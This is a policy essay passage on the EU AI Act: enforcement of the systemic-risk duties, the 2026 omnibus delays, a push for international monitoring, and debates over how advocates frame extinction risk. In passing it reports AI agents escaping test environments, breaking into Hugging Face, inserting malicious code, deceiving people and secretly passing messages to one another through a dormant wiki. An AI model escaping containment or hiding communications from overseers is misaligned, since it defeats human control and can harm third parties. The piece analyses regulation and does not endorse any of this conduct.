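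Lawyers and officials have argued much less about whether the break-in involved a systemic risk, even though Article 3(65) defines the term vaguely. The Act's basis in product safety law has caused much more trouble. Product safety law requires proof of safety before a sale, so a company that tests a dangerous model and never sells it may not have to prove that it is safe.

Even on the Commission's reading, the rules would have left most decisions to OpenAI. They could have required it to consider beforehand whether its agents might escape from a test, to choose safeguards, and to justify them to the AI Office. OpenAI would not have needed official permission to run the test, because the Act does not require a licence to develop models. The outside check that FLI proposed in 2022 would not have covered the test, since it applied only to systems about to go on sale. The Commission could not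 have enforced any of the Act's duties described here before 2 August.

Article 55 also encourages the kind of test from which the agents escaped, because it requires providers to look for dangerous capabilities, and a company can hardly find out whether a model is good at hacking without letting it try. Making companies test less would be a poor response. Rules on isolating tests would be more useful, but Article 55 does not specify how to keep a model under test away from the internet.

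The threat of a recall is also of limited use, because a company cannot withdraw a model it never put on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers could say they had shut down one model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what safeguards they might demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance, how companies should report incidents during testing. He points out that independent aviation investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as certified ones.

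Gori raised a related problem with the new Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. For most products this means something like theft. If an AI agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the escape, or whether the developer's efforts to prevent it also matter. FLI had criticised similar defences in 2020.

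### The Commission's response

The Commission first responded with warnings. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thinks this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

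Two other incidents showed how poorly the reporting system was working. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had spent two months using a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and sent the Commission an incident report, but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web observed that nobody had shown any measurable harm, and that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without causing damage. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI never filed the report that the Act required. If the Commission regards that report as compulsory, it is already applying the Act to incidents during testing.

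On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The Office had found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen confirmed the requests for information at a summit in Dublin, where she said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

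The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to the news site Rapporteur, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The question about monitoring comes from research on loss of control. Officials could ask it under a law that never mentions extinction, which is good evidence that the milder wording can cover at least some of what FLI feared.

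So far, the Commission has only asked questions in this case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. An investigation on that basis would be the first real test of the Commission's wide reading, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to contest that reading in court.

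Some of the groups that had campaigned on the Act want the Commission to go further. In November The Future Society, the French safety group CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their computing power and test results, since the strictest duties depend largely on companies' own declarations. In their letter, they called the summer's events "loss-of-control incidents", a term that would have been much harder to use in 2022, when there were no such incidents to cite.

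### The omnibus

While the AI Office was preparing to use its powers, lawmakers postponed much of the rest of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law amending the Act, moved the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the rules on AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

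| Vocabulary | Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Duties on the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer protection | Telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026, with some extra time for older systems |
| Fundamental rights | Bans on uses such as social scoring | Eight since February 2025; a ninth from December 2026 |
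| Fundamental rights | High-risk uses such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Product safety | AI in products that EU law already regulates | From 2 August 2028 |

The categories overlap, because the rules on hiring also work through conformity assessment and so belong partly to product safety. Still, the product safety rules take effect last, though their vocabulary is the oldest in the Act, while the rules on systemic risk, the newest term, are already in force.

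Lawmakers had practical reasons to treat the two sets of rules differently, so this does not show that they took catastrophe more seriously than discrimination. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year by the time of the omnibus, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following. These duties also concern few companies and one supervisor, and had been explained in the Code since July 2025. The rules on high-risk uses concern far more businesses and depend largely on national authorities that were not ready. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervising the market, although the deadline had been August 2025. When the Commission proposed the omnibus, it was still preparing guidance on how to classify high-risk systems and apply the requirements, according to the proposal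 published by the Council of the European Union.

The wording probably helped indirectly, because "systemic risk" came with a computing threshold that covered only a small number of companies, most of them not European. A government worried about the burden on its own businesses had much more to gain from delaying the rules on hiring software.

Rights arguments also had some success in the omnibus. Lawmakers used it to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. The victims were identifiable and the remedy was a simple prohibition, whereas the rules on hiring need standards, paperwork and inspectors.

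The delay matters to people already affected by such systems. Someone rejected for a job by a biased program can still rely on existing discrimination law, but the AI Act's requirements for that program will not apply until the end of 2027. Also delayed until then is the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, which rights groups had demanded in 2021. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for it until January 2027. The duties on developers that FLI and the rights groups jointly requested in 2022 have survived, but much of what else the rights groups wanted has been delayed.

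### The push for international monitoring

The AI Act gives the Commission little power over a laboratory that trains and tests a model abroad and never brings it to the EU market. This may be partly why the Commission has sought an international agreement while insisting that its own law is sufficient. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's position that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face fines or bans. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

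By early October the EU had backed an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing POLITICO, reports that Finland and Norway led the initiative and 20 other countries had signed it. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". Virkkunen replied that innovation depends on trust and that regulation helps to create it. She also cited cases from the summer in which agents escaped their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

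The EU renewed its efforts after the American midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global rules with Congress, though she expected this to take time. Virkkunen said that the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. A body that only monitored AI would have less power over companies than the AI Office has, but it might at least collect reports from laboratories whose models never go on sale in Europe.

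## Speaking openly of extinction in Brussels

In March 2023, while Parliament was still working on its version of the AI Act, FLI dropped the language of conformity assessment and publicly asked AI companies to stop. Three years later, another campaign group took a similar demand into the Parliament building. Both groups said openly what FLI's 2022 papers for lawmakers had left out, so the two campaigns are the nearest thing to a test of whether advocates could have managed without the legal wording.

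### The pause letter of 2023

On 29 March 2023, FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, warning of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories (quoted in Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). FLI asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they could not agree on this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). More than 1,100 people signed early on, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023).

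In its open letter calling for a pause in AI training, FLI wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. This is much blunter than anything in its 2022 papers on the AI Act, although the letter's main text, reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, does not contain the word "extinction".

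Some of the letter's requests would have fitted easily into EU law. FLI asked for auditing and certification, for liability when AI causes harm, and for officials to track very capable systems and large stocks of computing power. It had been asking EU lawmakers for the first two since 2020.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days later, suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation. The threshold later set in the AI Act is a little below the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, so the letter and the Act cover nearly the same models. But the pause would not have fitted the Act, because it would have made companies stop training above its threshold, whereas the Act only gives them extra duties.

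(The FAQ also shows that FLI had thought of a computing threshold four months before Brakel and Uuk advised the trilogue negotiators, although they left it out of that advice.)

Timing was another obstacle, because a six-month pause from the end of March would have ended before the negotiators reached a deal. The Act also does little to restrict a company that trains a model abroad and doesn't sell it in Europe. And the letter described a race in which each company keeps going because the others do. FLI thought the leading laboratories might privately welcome a pause if all of them had to observe it. The closest EU rule is in the Code of Practice, which bars a company from developing a model further while its risk is unacceptable. But each company applies this only to its own model, so its rivals can continue.

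FLI supported both the letter and the law. In the FAQ it listed the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive among the measures it had supported, and in July Brakel and Uuk mentioned extinction at the start of their paper for the negotiators. If FLI had kept the word out of its 2022 papers for fear of the reaction, it had evidently stopped worrying by then. It was still asking the EU for outside assessment of systems before they went on sale.

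### The meeting in Parliament

On 23 February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI held a conference inside the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member. PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt development of the most advanced AI. It counted eight of Parliament's 720 members in attendance and panellists from four political families. Almost everything known about the discussion comes from PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, which describes the event favourably.

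The main speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had helped FLI draft the 2023 letter. He told the members that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that most experts put the chance of human extinction from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at between 10 and 50 per cent. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. He had used the same comparison in the press the week before, as *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported.

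Russell's claim about most experts is too strong. The second International AI Safety Report, published that month with the backing of 30 countries and organisations including the EU, describes experts as divided over whether extinction is plausible, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. A member of Parliament who checked his claim might have trusted the next advocate less.

Nobody in the room seems to have objected. Kolář thanked PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, for sharing his worries, and said something terrible might happen if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, thought momentum was building towards a moratorium. Brando Benifei, the AI Act negotiator, called loss of control a real threat.

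Even here the conversation moved to more familiar subjects. Benifei cited a forecast that AI would replace 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries, and Russell talked about autonomous weapons. Risto Uuk of FLI could have spoken openly about extinction to this audience, but PauseAI's account records only his remarks about employment. He recalled a spokesperson at a leading AI company's workshop saying that the company would never again hire entry-level staff.

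Fournes told the members that the AI Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. PauseAI (2026) wanted the EU to open negotiations on a treaty that would pause frontier development until safety research had made demonstrable progress, with monitoring of computing power and enforceable red lines. Fournes argued that Europe had leverage because the most advanced chips depend on machines made by the Dutch company ASML, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. Controlling those machines could affect a laboratory that never sells anything in Europe, which a recall under the AI Act cannot do. But cutting off the suppliers of American laboratories would be far more hostile than fining the laboratories, and the EU has found even fines politically difficult.

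The immediate results were small. PauseAI credits the conference with prompting Benifei to suggest that the Code of Practice should restrict further development once a model passes certain capability thresholds. Bricmont agreed with the campaigners but told them she needed more public support before she could act. Lawmakers amended the AI Act in July without adding a pause.

By the autumn, members of Parliament were using stronger language. In a debate on 22 October, several of them compared AI's potential risks to those of nuclear weapons (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). On 12 November, Parliament adopted a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution is not law, and it dealt mainly with AI in elections and public administration. *MEPs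 push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the proposed agreement as covering technologies with "global security and societal implications", a phrase as broad as "systemic risk".

EU heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI the next day in Dublin. They discussed safety and agreed to return to the subject in February 2027. But most of what they announced concerned competitiveness, including about 30 billion euros for seven large computing centres, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

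Between the meeting with eight members and the change in Parliament, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Commission publicly mentioned recalling models. PauseAI may have prepared a few members to take those events seriously, but the events would probably have had most of their effect without it.

### Two critiques of longtermism

Some critics think advocates should keep extinction out of regulation, however they word it. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, made this case a few weeks after the negotiators' deal. CEPS's *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024) criticises longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority today, or even the overriding one.

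CEPS starts from how officials normally assess a law: they compare its likely effects with what would happen without it, and they discount effects that lie further in the future. Discounting allows for what else the money could have achieved and for the chance that the predicted effect never happens. CEPS argues that longtermists set the discount rate at zero. Since nearly everyone who will ever live is not yet born, the interests of future people then far outweigh those of people alive now, and policymakers have to put avoiding the worst case above everything else.

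CEPS draws two objections from this. The first is that longtermists who focus on a rogue superintelligence overlook other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and climate change, which AI might help prevent. The second is that they treat survival as the only goal, when present and future people also need education, decent work and healthy ecosystems. A regulator who slowed AI to avoid one remote danger might give up benefits in all these areas.

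The point about AI's benefits is fair, and anyone campaigning for an indefinite pause has to answer it. The argument about discounting is weaker, because it works only if the danger is far away. At 3 per cent a year, a harm 200 years from now counts for less than a three-hundredth of one today, but a harm ten years from now still counts for about three quarters. The people who lobbied on the AI Act were mostly worried about the nearer date. CEPS also conflates valuing future people less with discounting outcomes because they are uncertain. Longtermists generally reject the first but still multiply each outcome by its probability.

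People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists, since a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Beth Barnes, who heads the evaluator METR, made this argument in a podcast that The Irish Times quotes: "Even if you only care about current humans, the stakes are very high".

CEPS was also wrong about what longtermists want from legislators. It described them as wanting the opposite of an AI Act with concrete rules, but FLI had spent more than two years drafting concrete rules for that law. CEPS was relieved that the Act did not mention extinction and that regulators seemed not to have been swayed. The word is absent, but the leaked draft of the deal already had a recital on control problems and self-replicating models.

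In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, which had refused to support FLI's pause letter, published a more careful critique, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter, but they object to how longtermists compare risks.

Loi and colleagues think the method gives a false impression of precision. The probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials, but a probability of extinction from AI comes from experts' opinions about something that has never happened. Once an advocate multiplies even a small probability by a practically endless number of future lives, the result outweighs any present harm. Suppose that monitoring everybody's computer lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. If a trillion people might otherwise live in the future, the monitoring would count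 as saving a million of them, and a right to privacy has no obvious place in the calculation. In Loi and colleagues' view, no benefit elsewhere is large enough to override respect for rights.

Loi and colleagues also suspect a bias in how people choose which dangers to count. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, and weakened democracies might fail to cooperate against a threat to civilisation. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but think it gets less attention because it has more steps and is harder to model. They concede that showing how common the bias is would require empirical research.

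They have a strong case against letting such calculations decide policy. Their case is weaker against the rules that advocates proposed in Brussels, since none of FLI's amendments relied on counting future generations. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives stay "structurally at odds" as long as longtermists keep their method. Nevertheless, FLI and the rights groups agreed on duties for developers in 2022, and AlgorithmWatch itself backed such duties the following spring.

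### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

In April 2026, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, went further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). He compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives found a better method, which was to warn that their products might one day end civilisation. These warnings, he argues, made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and presented the executives as the only people who could manage the technology.

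Kayser-Bril's evidence is partly about timing. Lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act when executives signed the pause letter in March 2023, and none of those executives then paused. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He adds that Musk had diverted attention before, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary transport system, to obstruct a high-speed railway in California. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks they saw that the story worked and kept telling it.

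Loi and colleagues explain why talking about extinction might suit AI companies. The danger costs a company nothing in the near term, because its profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules on discrimination or energy use would cost it money now.

The lobbying record does not fit well with the idea that companies spread fear of extinction to escape regulation. Google opposed the computing threshold, critics saw the influence of Mistral and Aleph Alpha in the three governments' non-paper, and Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. These were the rules that people worried about catastrophe most wanted. If the companies did have such a strategy, it worked poorly, since the strict tier falls mostly on the large American companies Kayser-Bril has in mind.

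He also leaves out who wrote the letter. According to the FAQ, FLI's staff drafted it with Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Musk may have signed for selfish reasons, but those don't explain why the letter existed.

A weaker version of the charge still stands. A company can warn about AI in general while opposing each specific rule, and the warnings may still give it a reputation for responsibility. Industry had the access to do both. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The Code of Practice also leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

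Kayser-Bril also claims that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months after her speech. That November, however, the Commission's compromise kept binding duties for the most capable models, against the wishes of three large governments. The Commission's big retreat came two years later, when it proposed the omnibus. The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not those on the most capable models, which fit the pattern AlgorithmWatch feared, although lawmakers had practical reasons for this.

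By September 2026 some companies were seeking more than a good reputation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026) reported such appeals alongside growing fears of AI going rogue. It would be odd for a company that only wanted to avoid constraints to ask for this, though a sceptic could answer that a slowdown suits whoever is ahead.

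FLI had answered the charge of distraction in its FAQ. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, it replied "Absolutely not", and named discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms that deserved work. Experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, provide better evidence. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which counts against a simple trade-off between the two concerns. But a parliamentary committee has limited time, and nobody has shown that discussing superintelligence doesn't leave it less time for issues such as hiring software.

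### The dispute among advocates

People who fear extinction also disagree about whether to say so to officials. Some argued in 2023 that soft wording defeats its purpose. They gave the example of Michael Cohen, a researcher who had spoken at the House of Commons that January about the possibility of AI killing everyone. They argued that if a politician hears this and then asks a policy expert who plays it down, the politician will become less worried and more dismissive, and will not respect the expert more.

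The same people also objected that an official who has heard only about biased chatbots will accept tests for bias as a sufficient remedy. Parliament's corrigibility requirement, which disappeared in the 2023 negotiations, may be an example. No one can know whether a franker explanation would have saved it, but an official who didn't know why the word was there had little reason to defend it.

The case for soft wording is that officials may otherwise not listen at all. In 2026 the head of a French think tank that works on catastrophic risk described a joint submission by about ten civil society groups to an international consultation. Most of the groups had signed a public call for red lines on AI, but their submission named no specific danger, not even cyberattacks. They wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the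 whole submission. The think tank argued for two weeks about naming the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own text. Its head called the others' decision defensible. He admitted that his organisation had once removed a page about risks from its website to look more institutional, and had come to regret it.

Advocates in Brussels have some reason to fear that speaking openly of extinction will damage their credibility. CEPS compared the fear of superintelligence to the *Terminator* films. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* raised the suspicion that a movement was pursuing an agenda, just as the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. Once officials associate concern about extinction with a particular group, they may judge a proposal by who made it.

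Experience in Britain suggests the opposite, at least for legislators. In September 2026 more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to support a bill banning superintelligence. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described a similar bill in the United States. So plain wording did not stop politicians from publicly supporting a ban, but it had not produced a law. Signing a letter carries little risk for a backbencher, who would not have to enforce the ban as a minister would.

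A third position comes from someone who regularly briefs ministerial advisers and senior civil servants in Europe, and who thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. This person estimates that about 2 per cent of the policymakers they deal with know the argument well enough to have a view, and that another 10 per cent or so have heard something about it, mostly from people who dismiss it. The other 88 per cent, including some in important AI posts, have never had the conversation, and this person thinks more people are needed to have it with them.

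These are one person's guesses about their own contacts, and they probably date from before the break-ins of summer 2026. But they fit the figures on Commission meetings, and the head of the French think tank reported much the same from international bodies. If conversations have been so rare that most officials have yet to hear the argument, the wording of the first one may matter more to them than it would to people who already have an opinion.

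The Commission, meanwhile, showed that officials can discuss the subject without the vocabulary of either camp. According to The Irish Times, the Commission gave contracts in late 2025 to METR, the research group Epoch AI and EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models, to help it judge the risks of powerful models. One risk named in the procurement records is "loss of control", which "may result in large-scale safety or security threats". Barnes, whose organisation won one of the contracts, tells podcast listeners that they should "freak out" about this danger, while the Commission described it in the language of the Code of Practice and paid for tools to measure it.

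### Experiments on wording

In tests of how people react to different descriptions of AI's dangers, talk of extinction has done badly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

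Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children came second, with less variation between the three versions. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three findings from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with things they cannot relate to themselves. Their survey did not test these explanations, and one result fits poorly with the first. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they scored better than extinction. The abstractness of extinction may put people off more than the thought of death does. If so, an advocate could speak openly about catastrophe by describing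 an engineered pandemic, which the Code of Practice already covers.

The method is also limited because forced choices can rank messages but cannot show whether any of them would get someone to act. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely saw them as a political issue and felt that retraining was their own responsibility.

Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. It scored each harm on an index of how willing people were to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

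The index seems to score each harm relative to the most effective one, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were moved, and extinction may have had some effect on its own. The two studies' results also differ on jobs, which came first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain, where a different set of harms was tested. Social Change Lab itself warned, in its funding proposal on the grants website Manifund, that messages which work in a controlled setting might not mobilise people outside it.

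Neither study tested EU officials or people in an EU country. AI Office officials read long documents as part of their job, can ask a lawyer or an engineer about them, and don't need to be moved to sign a petition. Advocates may meet the same official many times, so an argument that fails in a 30-second message could succeed over a year. Both studies also came before the incidents of summer 2026, which provided concrete examples of loss of control that had been missing.

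The results matter more for politicians such as Bricmont, who want to see public support before they act. PauseAI seems to have drawn that conclusion, although it is about as outspoken on extinction as any group in Europe. After the Brussels conference it ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used fears about employment to start a conversation about catastrophe. In France the campaign produced more than a thousand emails to decision-makers. It carries the same risk as FLI's early papers, because politicians who receive emails about jobs may respond only with employment measures such as retraining.
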